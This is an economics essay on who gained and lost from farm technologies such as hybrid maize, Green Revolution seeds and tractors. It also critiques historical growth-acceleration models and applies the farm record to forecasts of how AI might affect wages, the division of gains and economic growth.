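*Research Costs and Social Returns* (Griliches, 1958) compares what Americans had spent on developing hybrid maize with the benefit to the country. It measures the benefit as consumers' surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid. *The Impact of High-Yielding Rice Varieties in Latin America* (Scobie and Posada, 1976) cites the result as a return of 35 percent a year, and lists similar or higher returns for research on Mexican wheat, Japanese rice and Brazilian cotton. But a country can earn a high return while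 some of its farmers suffer large losses. According to *The Green Revolution at the End of the Twentieth Century* (Evenson and Gollin, 2001), the long wait for a suitable hybrid cost Alabama's farmers money, because maize prices fell as costs fell in other states.

Evenson and Gollin also estimated what food would have cost without the Green Revolution. They used a model of world farm trade that covers 18 products and 37 countries or groups of countries, and removed the productivity gains that plant breeding had brought to developing countries since 1965. In a second version, they also removed a quarter of the other productivity gains. They estimated that food crops in 1999 would have cost 35 to 66 percent more than they did.

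Without the new varieties, farmers in rich countries would have responded to higher prices by growing and exporting more, which limits the size of the effect. Those farmers were therefore among the losers from the Green Revolution. The gains to poor buyers were large. In the same model, the share of young children in developing countries who were malnourished would have been six to eight percentage points higher without the new varieties, and 12 to 15 points higher in South Asia.

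Evenson and Gollin later concluded in *Assessing the impact of the green revolution, 1960 to 2000* that farmers benefited only where their costs fell by more than prices did. Farmers who grew the same crops without the yield gains lost income, as Mantell reported for the news site SciDev.Net.

### Rice in Colombia

Colombia is a useful case because Scobie and Posada traced gains and losses by household income. Farmers began planting high-yielding rice in the mid-1960s, and by 1974 it covered 99 percent of irrigated rice land. Between 1965–69 and 1970–74, the average farm price fell by 28 percent in real terms and the cost of growing a ton fell by 30 percent, so growers passed nearly all of the percentage saving on to buyers.

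Rice was the largest single source of calories in the Colombian diet, so poor households gained most from the new rice. The poorest group, with incomes under 6,000 pesos a year, gained an average of 385 pesos, nearly 13 percent of income. The richest group gained 135 pesos, or 0.1 percent. The poorer half of households received 14 percent of the country's income and about 62 percent of the net gains.

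According to the same estimates, rice growers would have earned more if the varieties had never arrived. Some 6,000 small farmers who grew rice without irrigation were hit hardest. They gained little from the new varieties but still had to sell at the lower price. Unirrigated farms produced half of the country's rice harvest in 1966 and only 9 percent in 1975.

Scobie and Posada used a supply elasticity of 0.235 and a demand elasticity of 0.449. Under the parallel rule, growers would have kept about two-thirds of the saving. The result therefore depends on the assumption about costs, but the loss to farmers without irrigation does not, because they had no saving to offset the lower price.

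Government policy also affected who gained. Colombia protected its manufacturers from imports, which kept its currency overvalued and made rice exports unprofitable. Scobie and Posada expected that if the country began to export regularly, future gains would go to growers and foreign buyers instead of Colombian consumers.

### The treadmill

In 1958 the American farm economist Willard Cochrane described how these price changes affect a single farmer. He called the process a treadmill because farmers must keep adopting new technology just to stay where they are. In the example below, which uses the closed market from the first table, wheat sells for $250 a tonne and the new seed cuts the cost of growing it from $230 to $200.

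| Stage | Price | Profit per tonne, with the new seed | Profit per tonne, with the old seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the seed | $250 | – | $20 |
| A few farmers adopt it | $250 | $50 | $20 |
| Many adopt it | $240 | $40 | $10 |
| Nearly all adopt it | $230 | $30 | $0 |
| Rents catch up (tenant farmers) | $230 | $20 | −$10 |

The first farmers to adopt a new technology sell at the old price and make large profits. As others follow, the price falls, and late adopters switch to limit their losses. Those who never switch end up with no profit and often sell or lease their land to a neighbour who did.

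The last row shows why farmers who rent may gain nothing in the end. Once wheat land earns an extra $10 a tonne, tenants bid against one another for it until the rent has risen by about that much. Farmers can get more fertilizer or machinery from the rest of the economy at the going price, but they cannot get more land, so the gain goes to the landowner. On land that yields 3.2 tonnes a hectare, the extra rent is $32 a year, and an investor who wants a 4 percent return would pay $800 more for that hectare. The family that owned the land when the seed arrived receives this gain, and the next generation of farmers has to buy land at the higher price.

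The American record fits the broad pattern. Between 1930 and 1960, farms disappeared at a rate of more than 300 a day. Farmers who stayed and expanded have done well. According to *What steam power and generative AI have in common*, the median farm household earned $95,418 in 2022, compared with $74,580 for all households. Most farm households earn the bulk of their income outside farming. The median for households with large farms was $505,833. Hired workers such as fruit pickers are at the low end of the income range, and about half of hired crop workers are unauthorised migrants.

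These figures leave out everyone who quit farming. Many moved to better-paid work, but a young farmhand could take a factory job more easily than a farmer in his fifties with debts and too little land. National averages do not separate the two groups.

### Small farms and regions the seeds did not suit

Poor farmers in developing countries often eat much of what they grow. They keep the whole cost saving on that part of the harvest, and a lower price hurts them only on the part they sell. Hayami and Herdt (1977) built this into the standard model in *Market Price Effects of Technological Change on Income Distribution in Semisubsistence Agriculture*. They found that when supply grows faster than demand, small farmers gain at least as much as large ones over a range of plausible values.

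The table shows why, using the same $20 fall in price. The third column assumes that adopters save $30 on each tonne they grow, and the last assumes that they save $10, which is the average saving in the proportional case.

| Household | Share of harvest sold | Gain per tonne, $30 saving | Gain per tonne, $10 saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large farm, new seed | 90% | +$12 | −$8 |
| Small farm, new seed | 20% | +$26 | +$6 |
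| Large farm, old seed | 90% | −$18 | −$18 |
| Small farm, old seed | 20% | −$4 | −$4 |
| Landless family, per tonne bought | – | +$20 | +$20 |

Alauddin and Tisdell (1986) applied the model to Bangladesh in *Market analysis, technical change and income distribution in semi-subsistence agriculture*. They found that the new rice had greatly increased the gains to consumers and tended to make the real incomes of city dwellers more equal.

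Farmers who could not use the new seed were in the same position as the old-seed farms in the table. Renkow (1994), in *Technology, production environment, and household income*, simulated the effects of a 13.8 percent rise in wheat yields that occurred only in Pakistan's well-watered regions.

| Change in real income | Closed to trade | Open to trade |
|---|---|---|
| Large farms, well-watered regions | −0.8% | +5.9% |
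| Small farms, well-watered regions | −0.2% | +5.3% |
| Large farms, other regions | −4.0% | +0.1% |
| Small farms, other regions | +1.7% | +0.3% |
| Landless, well-watered regions | +3.6% | +1.2% |
| Landless, other regions | +3.1% | +0.6% |
| Urban poor | +2.2% | 0.0% |

The results match the rule from the first section. With open trade, the farmers who adopt the seed keep the gain. In a closed economy the price falls, and the main winners are people who buy wheat, including small farmers in regions the seed did not reach.

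Small farmers did worse in a similar simulation for Philippine rice, which Renkow also reports. Those in the favoured areas lost 7.7 percent of their income, while landlords there gained 7.5 percent. Prices did not change in that simulation, so lower rice prices cannot explain the loss.

Migration and continued plant breeding softened the losses of bypassed regions. The spread of new wheat in the Indian Punjab drew in labourers from other states and narrowed the gap in wages. According to Evenson and Gollin, Indian farmers would have planted the first generation of new rice on only about 35 percent of their irrigated and rain-fed rice land, but later varieties that resisted pests and disease raised the share planted with new rice to more than 80 percent. Adapting the seed took much longer in sub-Saharan Africa, where research programmes in the 1960s and 1970s released varieties from Asia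 and Latin America that few farmers found useful.

### Did the Green Revolution widen inequality?

Critics argued from the beginning that the new seeds favoured farmers who already had water, credit and fertilizer. In an influential 1971 book, the political scientist Francine Frankel reported that sharecroppers in the Burdwan district of West Bengal used little or no fertilizer and that none had tried the new rice. Donald Freebairn reviewed more than 300 studies in 1995. About four-fifths of those that reached a conclusion about inequality found that it had risen, both between farms and between regions. Essays and multi-country studies were more likely to reach this conclusion than case studies of particular places in India or the Philippines.

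Later data on who planted the seed weaken the argument about small farms. In a Bangladeshi survey of 1979–80, farms under 0.4 hectares had 86 percent of their dry-season rice land in modern varieties, compared with 52 percent for farms over 3 hectares. Across Indian states in the mid-1970s, adoption depended much more on water than on farm size. Frankel made her observations when the seed was new and fertilizer was scarce, so she may have recorded a delay that small farmers later made up.

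The varieties also needed about 20 percent more labour per hectare than the old ones, which helped people without land. In the Thanjavur district of southern India, real incomes rose between 1965 and 1970 by 13 percent for landless labourers, 12 percent for farmers as a whole and 18 percent for the farmers with the most land.

Yet in many places rents rose while wages stagnated. In *The Green Revolution*, Hayami and Ruttan (1984) attribute this to population growth. The farm labour force in South and Southeast Asia was growing by 1.0 to 2.5 percent a year, and farmland by 1 percent or less. More workers on each hectare push wages down and rents up, whether or not farmers adopt new seed.

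In a hypothetical economy where labour receives half of farm income, the labour force grows by 2 percent a year and land by 1 percent, output per worker and wages would both fall by about 0.5 percent a year without productivity growth. After 20 years, wages would be about a tenth lower. Evenson and Gollin estimate that breeding added roughly 1 percent a year to Asian farm productivity in the 1970s and 1980s, enough to reverse that fall. In sub-Saharan Africa it added a quarter as much, which would not have been enough.

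Renkow reaches a similar judgment about wages, which he says rose little in most areas that adopted the seed quickly but would probably have been lower without it. He cites chapters on the Philippines, Indonesia, Bangladesh, Thailand and Nepal in a 1994 book edited by Cristina David and Keijiro Otsuka. Those chapters found that migration spread part of the gain to districts the seed did not suit.

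The evidence that the seeds widened gaps between regions is better than the evidence that they widened gaps within villages. Where land ownership was already very unequal, large landowners got most of the money even from a seed that helped every farmer by the same percentage.

### Horses and farmhands

In the 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief warned that computers could do to human workers what tractors had done to farm horses. Horses were as strong as ever, but tractors could do the same work for less. There was almost no other work for horses that was worth more than their upkeep, so farmers stopped breeding most of them.

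Farmhands lost work to the same machines that replaced horses, but they could take other jobs and buy the cheaper food, and some owned land that rose in value. The farm record contains nothing like the horses' fate for people as a group.

Leontief's comparison of workers to horses would hold if machines could do every job for less than it costs a person to live. Wages would then be too low to live on without property or public support. Tractors took over pulling but left other work to people. Forecasters who expect AI to do all work are predicting something closer to what happened to horses, although people, unlike horses, can own the machines or vote to tax them.

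### Who owned the seed, and who owns the AI

So far we have assumed that the technology is free. If somebody owns it, the owner can charge farmers a fee and keep part of the saving. In the closed market with a $30 saving, a fee leaves less of that $30 for everyone else.

| Seller of the technology | Fee per tonne | Consumers gain | Farmers gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public institute, no fee | $0 | $20.00 | $10.00 |
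| Many competing firms | $3 | $18.00 | $9.00 |
| One protected firm | $25 | $3.30 | $1.70 |

The Green Revolution was close to the first row. Evenson and Gollin counted more than 8,000 new varieties between 1965 and 1998, of which private firms had bred fewer than 5 percent. Aid donors and governments paid for the rest. Farmers could save wheat and rice seed and pass it on, so nobody could have collected a large fee for it.

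Hybrid maize was different because farmers had to buy fresh seed every year. Monthly Review's *The Political Economy of Hybrid Corn* disputes economists' claims that only society gained from it, and treats hybrid seed as a way for business to gain control of maize growing. Seed companies clearly profited, but if a hybrid yields enough extra maize, farmers can also be better off after paying for the seed.

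Leading AI models are even less like public seed than hybrid maize was. A few companies sell access to them, and customers cannot save or copy what they rent. Models that anyone may download are the closest equivalent to saved seed, though users still have to pay for the computers that run them. Epoch AI nevertheless reported in September 2026 that prices were falling fast. Users benefit from lower prices, but sellers may still be keeping much of the gain, because their costs may be falling even faster.

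For most of the gain to reach users, AI companies would have to compete hard enough to keep fees near cost, and the firms that use AI would have to compete too. A law firm that cuts its costs by a third will cut its prices only if clients can go elsewhere. Early adopters would profit for a while, as on Cochrane's treadmill, and then lose the advantage as rivals caught up. If customers buy little more of a service when it gets cheaper, as with food, its price would fall furthest and its share of spending would shrink.

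Owners would keep most of the gain if one or two companies stayed well ahead, or if something AI needs remained scarce, as land did in farming. For AI, the scarce input might be advanced chips, electricity or sites for data centres, and whoever owned it could collect much of the gain even if AI companies earned little. In the extreme Anthropic scenario, labour's share of American income falls from 60 percent to 45 percent by 2030.

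Wages would rise if AI raised the demand for work that people still do, as the new rice raised the demand for planting and harvesting. If AI mostly replaced workers, as tractors replaced farmhands, their wages would depend on how many well-paid jobs remained elsewhere and how easily they could move into them. Even workers whose pay did not rise could gain as buyers, as Colombia's poorest households did when rice became cheap. For that to happen, AI would have to lower the price of things poor families spend a lot on, and much of their budget now goes on rent.

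## How to judge the claim that farming once sped up growth

Tractors and new seeds did not change the growth rate of national economies, so people who expect explosive growth from AI often cite the origin of farming instead. On the usual account, the world economy grew many times faster after people took up farming, and many times faster again after the Industrial Revolution. In a debate with Clancy, Besiroglu called acceleration on this scale "perhaps actually something of a historical norm". If growth has already jumped twice, a third jump caused by AI would fit the pattern, and the steady 2 percent growth of the past 150 years may be temporary.

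Clancy agreed that past accelerations mean there is some chance of another, but added that economists do not usually attribute those accelerations to a sudden influx of intelligence.

The speed-up in growth during industrialization is well documented, but the evidence that farming also sped up growth is much weaker because it depends on population estimates for periods thousands of years before the first censuses.

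### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), by the economist Robin Hanson, describes history as a series of growth modes and assumes that output doubles at a fixed interval within each one. In this model, a faster-growing kind of economy starts as a small part of the old one and eventually outgrows it. The doubling times below are estimates from the 2000 revision, and the growth rates are calculated from them.

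| Mode | World output doubles every | Growth, % a year | Largest part of the economy from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003 | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08 | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 11.6 | 2020 |

The world economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If the next mode of growth were faster than industry by a similar factor, world output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. This projection comes from those two ratios and a third, which compares growth under hunting with the growth of animal brains over 550 million years. Hanson admitted that the projection sounds fantastic, but thought earlier transitions would have sounded just as fantastic in advance.

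The model has a mixed forecasting record. When Hanson refitted it using only data up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the twentieth century, but output grew 37-fold. The later fit has overestimated growth. In its formula, growth at the 2020 crossover is the average of the farming and industrial rates, or about 5.5 percent a year. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7 percent a year.

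### Kremer's loop between people and ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, offers a reason for growth to speed up. Output depends on technology, people and land:

*Y* = *A* *p*^*α* *T*^(1−*α*)

Here *A* stands for technology and *p* for the number of people. Land, *T*, is fixed, so it can be set to 1. Income per person is then *A* *p*^(*α*−1). Because *α* is less than 1, adding people to the same land leaves less for each of them.

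The model follows Thomas Malthus in assuming that population grows when income is above some level *ȳ* and shrinks when income is below it. Population therefore settles at

*p* = (*A* / *ȳ*)^(1/(1−*α*))

If land's share of output, 1 − *α*, is one third, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports about 3 percent more people at the same income per person.

Kremer then assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, and that everybody can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, so technology grows at the rate *gp*, where *g* is research productivity per person. Combining the two assumptions gives

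growth rate of population = [*g* / (1 − *α*)] × *p*

With ordinary exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. Under this equation, doubling the population also doubles its growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250, and an unlimited number of doublings fit into 2,000 years. This pattern, called hyperbolic growth, reaches infinity after 1/*r* years, where *r* is the current growth rate. A population growing by 2 percent a year, as the world's did in the 1960s, would reach infinity in 50 years.

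Growth can accelerate even if ideas become harder to find. In a version of the model where each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, the population growth rate rises with roughly the two-thirds power of population, so growth still accelerates, but more slowly.

The loop broke in the twentieth century because richer people had fewer children. World population growth has since fallen to about 1 percent a year. Besiroglu argues that AI could restore the loop, because a larger economy could pay for more AI workers, which would produce more ideas and enlarge the economy further. Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth uses the same history and loop to argue that growth of 30 percent a year is plausible this century if AI can replace human labour.

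### Roodman's fitted curve

Researchers have fitted hyperbolic curves to world population since 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Instead, population growth began to slow within about a decade.

David Roodman, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, built a more careful version for total world output. In simplified form, the model in Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, is

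growth rate = *s* *Y*^*B* + depreciation + random shocks

Growth is constant if *B* is zero and rises in proportion to output if *B* is 1, as it does with population in Kremer's basic model. Roodman puts *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, using estimates back to 10,000 BC. At that value, each doubling of the world economy raises this part of its growth rate by almost half.

Any value of *B* above zero eventually sends output to infinity. The median date for this in Roodman's projections is 2047. The model's probability that it never happens is about 1 in 10^69, but that figure holds only if the model is exactly right. Roodman does not expect infinite output. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest and could surge, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse.

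### Counting people who left no records

These models do not independently confirm one another, because most of their early population figures come from the same 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Kremer and Roodman both used the atlas. DeLong (1998) combined Kremer's population figures with estimated incomes to get world output, and Hanson fitted growth modes to DeLong's series. The historian Angus Maddison's well-known estimates also draw heavily on the atlas for years before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023).

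For earlier dates, researchers multiply a guess at population density by a guess at the inhabited area. The biologist Edward Deevey put world population at 1 million in 300,000 BC by assuming 0.012 people per square kilometre on 85 million square kilometres. Hanson replaced some of Deevey's figures with a 1984 estimate of half a million people. Roodman noticed that the density and area behind that estimate multiply to 9.65 million people. Kenneth Weiss, who made the estimate, readily assumed that he had made a mistake.

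One widely used database gives error ranges of 25 percent either way for 1700, 75 percent for AD 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BC. The table compares Kremer's reported growth rates with those that a strictly proportional rule predicts when set to match the rate for 1500.

| Starting year | Population, millions | Growth over the next period, % a year | Growth if proportional to population, % a year |
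|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.07 | 0.004 |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1750 | 720 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81 | 2.60 |

The rule works well from AD 1000 to the 1960s but badly before that. Growth in 4000 BC was 17 times the predicted rate. Growth in the two centuries after AD 1 was no faster than in 4000 BC, although there were 24 times as many people. On these figures, growth jumped around 5000 BC and then showed no clear trend for thousands of years.

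Even that pattern depends on the population estimate for AD 1. With the estimate of 170 million, average growth rises from 0.037 percent a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1 to 0.061 percent between AD 1 and 1500. If the population was instead 255 million, which is well within the stated range of error, growth slows from 0.042 to 0.034 percent.

### What radiocarbon dates add

Archaeologists can also track ancient populations by counting radiocarbon-dated remains. Living things absorb radioactive carbon, which decays at a known rate after they die, so a laboratory can date charcoal, bone or seeds from an old campsite. More people leave more remains, so the number dated to each century gives a rough guide to whether a region's population was rising. Researchers must correct for the loss of older material, which has had longer to rot away. The method shows only relative change, not the number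 of people.

In *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, Zahid, Robinson and Kelly estimated population growth from 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, that population grew by about 0.041 percent a year, enough to double every 1,700 years. Published figures for Europe, where people were taking up farming, gave about the same rate, as did figures for Australia and North America as a whole. Zahid and colleagues conclude that farming did not speed up long-run population growth, and suggest that the global climate or human biology regulated growth instead.

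Skeletons from early farming villages point to a rise of about two births per woman. Under Zahid and colleagues' assumptions about survival, a population grows by 0.04 percent a year if women average 4.11 children and by twice that if they average 4.15. Two extra births would therefore have made the population grow extremely fast unless deaths rose almost as much. Other archaeological work is consistent with such a rise in deaths. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* describes farming as bringing both high fertility and high mortality, and *A model of long-term population growth* notes that births and deaths must have moved back towards balance within a few centuries.

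The radiocarbon method can miss booms and crashes in population, a serious limitation that Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020) show in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers*. Forager populations in recent times have often grown by 1 to 3 percent a year. At those rates, 100 people would become billions in under 2,000 years, so ancient groups must have boomed and crashed repeatedly. Tallavaara and Jørgensen simulated such a population, drew 5,000 dates from it and tried to recover its history. The dates showed only its long-run average size, which followed how much food the land could provide.

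That is a good reason to doubt any conclusion about births and deaths drawn from a rate of 0.04 percent. It matters less for growth forecasts, which depend on the long-run average. The radiocarbon average is also close to the 0.037 percent in the atlas figures for 10,000 BC to AD 1. The two sources differ mainly on whether growth was steady over that period or slow at first and then much faster.

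Another radiocarbon study, *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations* (Lima, Gayo and colleagues, 2024), supports part of Kremer's theory. It found that in eight large regions, growth sped up as population rose during each expansion, then slowed, as one would expect if more people produced better technology until the land filled up. The main shift came about 10,400 years ago in the Middle East, 6,400 years ago in Europe and 3,900 years ago in West Africa. Australia had one about 2,300 years ago, when people there still lived mainly by foraging, so farming was not the only possible trigger.

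### How slowly farming spread

Even where farming clearly replaced foraging, the change took centuries. *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* (Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues, 2025) models farmers moving into land that foragers already occupied. When the foragers started out ten times as numerous, the farmers generally overtook them within 400 years. The foragers rarely disappeared in less than 300 years. In southern Scandinavia, the edge of the farmed area did not move for more than a thousand years after about 5200 BC. Farming spread north quickly after 4000 BC, largely because farmers moved there.

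A new way of producing food could therefore grow quickly in one valley and barely affect the world total. In the atlas figures, world population rose only from 4 million to 5 million between 10,000 and 5000 BC, although people were already farming in the Middle East.

### More people, but not richer ones

Early farming mainly increased the number of people, whereas forecasts of AI's effect are mostly about income per person, or about total output in a country whose population hardly changes.

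Roodman's series uses an income of $400 a year per person in 10,000 BC, a guess at bare subsistence. Maddison estimates world income per person at $467 for AD 1, $453 for 1000 and $566 for 1500. By these figures, income per person rose by about 40 percent in 11,500 years, or 0.003 percent a year. So "world output" before 1500 is little more than a population estimate multiplied by a nearly constant income.

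Evidence on health is limited but does not suggest much improvement. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* finds that population rose markedly in the central Mediterranean when farming arrived about 8,100 years ago, while changes in diet and body size were mixed.

The farming episode is therefore not a precedent for the bet between MacAskill and Moll, which is about output per person, but it could be one for total output. If AI workers replaced the extra people in Kremer's loop, output would grow without more people to feed, and income per person could rise as it never did for early farmers.

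### One accelerating curve or a few jumps

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on long-term risks, makes the most detailed criticism of the historical argument in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He accepts that growth accelerated around the Industrial Revolution but finds very little evidence that this continued an older trend. He says Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph. When he fitted growth to a power of population using data up to 1700, the power lay between −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes zero, which would mean no acceleration.

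Garfinkel finds a few separate jumps in growth at least as plausible as a single curve, because growth seems to have had different causes in each era. Human evolution and climate may have driven growth among foragers. Farmers cleared land, bred better crops and acquired draught animals, and industrial economies added fossil fuels and organised science. Some of the growth after 1500 also came from the one-off arrival of maize and potatoes from the Americas.

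Evidence from more recent centuries also suggests that growth has sped up in steps. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that total factor productivity rises by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages, and that those amounts increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930.

In a reply to Garfinkel's critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, Roodman argues that Garfinkel mostly tests whether growth rises in exact proportion to size, although any positive relationship is enough to make growth explode. He grants that growth may come in episodes. His own model, fitted to output up to 1700, gives only about a 10 percent chance of output as high as it was in 1820. But he doesn't find the idea of episodes reassuring, because Hanson's model consists of episodes and predicts even faster growth in the future. He also puts significant weight on the possibility that the episodes are all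 in the past.

Another reply, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, accepts that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too unreliable to use. He argues that the remaining data still show clear acceleration since 1500 and over very long periods, and that a single curve explains the data with fewer adjustable numbers than three separate growth rates. Garfinkel answered that a change spread over several centuries would also look smooth, so the data since 1500 cannot show which explanation is right. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, which defends the accelerating view, calls the fit reasonable but ambiguous.

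Kremer found support for the loop between people and ideas that does not depend on world totals. Among societies isolated from one another, those that began with more people had faster growth in technology and population. But there are only a few such societies, and they differed in many ways besides size.

The long flat stretch in the atlas figures slightly favours jumps, but the figures are so poor that this is weak evidence. For an AI forecast, whether past growth came in jumps matters less than whether another acceleration is likely, and both sides' models allow one.

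### What odds the early record supports

A forecaster who treats accelerations in growth as random events has to choose whether to estimate their chance per year or per doubling of output. Two accelerations in about 12,000 years would imply a chance of roughly 0.2 percent per decade. But Christiano thinks the chance should depend on how much the economy grows, rather than on how many years pass. In Hanson's model, world output doubled about 26 times over three growth modes, and growth changed mode twice, which gives a chance of about 8 percent per doubling. If output doubles every 19 years, that is about 4 percent per decade.

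The two answers differ by a factor of about 25, and both are calculated as if the farming jump were real. If only the industrial jump counts, each falls by half. Neither uses any information about AI. The early record is therefore a reason not to treat the recent 2 percent growth rate as a law, but a high probability of explosive growth must rest mostly on evidence about AI.

The evidence for a sudden jump is even weaker. Some 5,000 years passed between the first farms and the faster growth in the atlas figures. The annual growth rate of world population then took two centuries to rise from 0.45 percent in the late 1700s to its peak of 2 percent in the 1960s.

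## How to turn the farm record into a forecast for AI

Nobody counted the first farmers, so the origin of farming is a poor basis for a forecast. Economists have much better data on tractors and the Green Revolution, and a forecaster can apply those data to AI in five steps:

1. Fix the quantity and the date. The example below uses American income per person ten years from now, compared with a trend of 2 percent growth a year.
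2. Take a base rate from the record, meaning how much a farm technology raised income and over how many years.
3. Adjust it for each difference between AI and that technology, with a reason and, where possible, a number.
4. Check the result against current data.
5. Report a range, and estimate separately the chance of anything the record does not cover.

### How many Green Revolutions a forecast needs

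The main estimate by Gollin and colleagues, taken at face value, is that high-yielding varieties (HYVs) doubled income per person in developing countries between 1965 and 2010. Spread over 45 years, that doubling adds ln(2)/45, or about 1.5 percentage points, to yearly growth. The table repeats the calculation for smaller effects and shorter periods.

| Farm effect | Gain in income | Points a year over 45 years | Over 20 years | Over 10 years |
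|---|---|---|---|---|
| HYVs, face value | 100% | 1.5 | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| HYVs, low end of the statistical range | 30% | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| HYVs, share-times-saving formula | 19% | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| American tractors, Steckel and White | 8.7% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The calculation can also convert a growth forecast into an equivalent number of Green Revolutions. Ten years of 15 percent annual growth multiply income by 4.05, and ten years of 2 percent growth multiply it by 1.22. The ratio is 3.32, and ln(3.32) is 1.20, or 1.7 times ln(2). For a forecast of 15 percent growth for a decade to be right, AI would therefore need to have the effect of 1.7 Green Revolutions.

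| Farm effect | Needed for a decade of 4.5% growth | Of 15% growth | Of 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| HYVs, face value | 0.35 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| HYVs, low end of the range | 0.9 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| HYVs, formula | 1.4 | 6.9 | 13.9 |
| American tractors | 2.9 | 14.4 | 29 |

Using the low end of the estimate's statistical range instead of its face value makes every forecast look 2.6 times as demanding. If Moscona is right that better farming did not raise national income on average, no number of Green Revolutions would be enough. A decade of 4.5 percent growth would take less than one Green Revolution on the first two readings in the table but 1.4 on the formula's reading. Growth of 15 percent would take more than one on every reading. AI would also have to deliver those gains in ten years instead of 45, almost eight times the original pace.

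Some people in the industry expect more than that. Moll and Imas quote the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who advises people to allow for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. They read this as growth of 100 percent a year, which would be nearly one Green Revolution every year.

### How fast AI will spread

Seed companies need a growing season to multiply a new seed, but an AI company can update its model for every customer on the same day. Firms have also adopted AI quickly. The Census data imply that adoption will take about nine years to rise from 10 to 90 percent of firms, if all firms eventually use AI.

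Most of those firms use AI lightly, however, and earlier technologies took a long time to go from first use to heavy use. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of power in the American economy until 1920. Hybrid maize, by contrast, replaced older varieties in Iowa in about four years because farmers could plant it in the same fields with the same machinery. AI is like hybrid maize in programming, where it fits into work people already do on computers, but in a hospital or a building firm it may be more like electricity.

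This supports a shorter period than the 45 years of the Green Revolution. Twenty years is a reasonable middle value. Ten years would require firms to go from light use to full reorganisation faster than they did with electricity.

### How much of the economy AI affects

Farming was only 17.4 percent of the American economy in 1910. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work at about a third of GDP, and Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek use 60 percent in their example. Steckel and White estimate that tractors raised national income by half a percent for each percent of GDP that farming represented. At the same rate, AI would raise income by about 17 percent if it affects a third of the economy, and by 30 percent if it affects 60 percent.

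This scaling may be too generous, for two reasons. First, tractors and related machines cut farm labour by 58 percent, which is more labour than the 14 to 56 percent productivity gains in the AI trials would save. Second, farmhands who lost their jobs could move to better-paid industrial work, whereas AI may displace people who already have some of the best-paid jobs.

The second problem is more serious for the Green Revolution, because much of its gain came from farmers moving to jobs where they produced far more. A forecast for the United States that uses the full doubling assumes that AI will produce an equivalent gain.

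### Physical work and regulation

AI that works only on computers can't do the physical work that makes up much of the economy. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, but construction, care and repair still depend on people. The farm record supports caution here, because growers of delicate fruit still hire pickers.

Robots may shorten this delay. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, write that progress is slower in robotics than in cognitive tasks but is continuing. They also show that machines able to do all work would eventually become profitable even without further improvement, because wages keep rising while the cost of building a robot does not. Their argument doesn't establish when this would happen, so it gives little reason to raise a ten-year forecast.

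Regulation can delay a technology that already works. American farmers could buy genetically modified soybeans in the mid-1990s, but Brazil legalised them only in 2003. Software is harder to keep out of a country than seed, but governments can still decide whether an AI may prescribe drugs or sign a contract, and those decisions affect some of the most valuable uses.

### Chips can multiply, and land could not

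Investors can buy more computing power, but farmers had to share a nearly fixed amount of land. *Import AI 459* reports estimates that American spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, and that computing capacity grew by more than 200 percent a year.

Trammell and Korinek work out what this could mean if machines come to replace people throughout production. In their model, output needs land (which stands for all natural resources) along with people and machines. Savings turn into more machines, so output settles at a steady growth rate:

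growth of output = growth of technology / share of output earned by inputs that cannot be accumulated

Today the main input that investors cannot accumulate is labour, which earns about two-thirds of output. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, output grows by 1.5 percent. Once machines can do all the work, land is the only such input left. If land earns 5 percent of output, the same 1 percent improvement makes output grow by 20 percent a year. If land earned a third of output, as in Kremer's model of farming societies, growth would be 3 percent.

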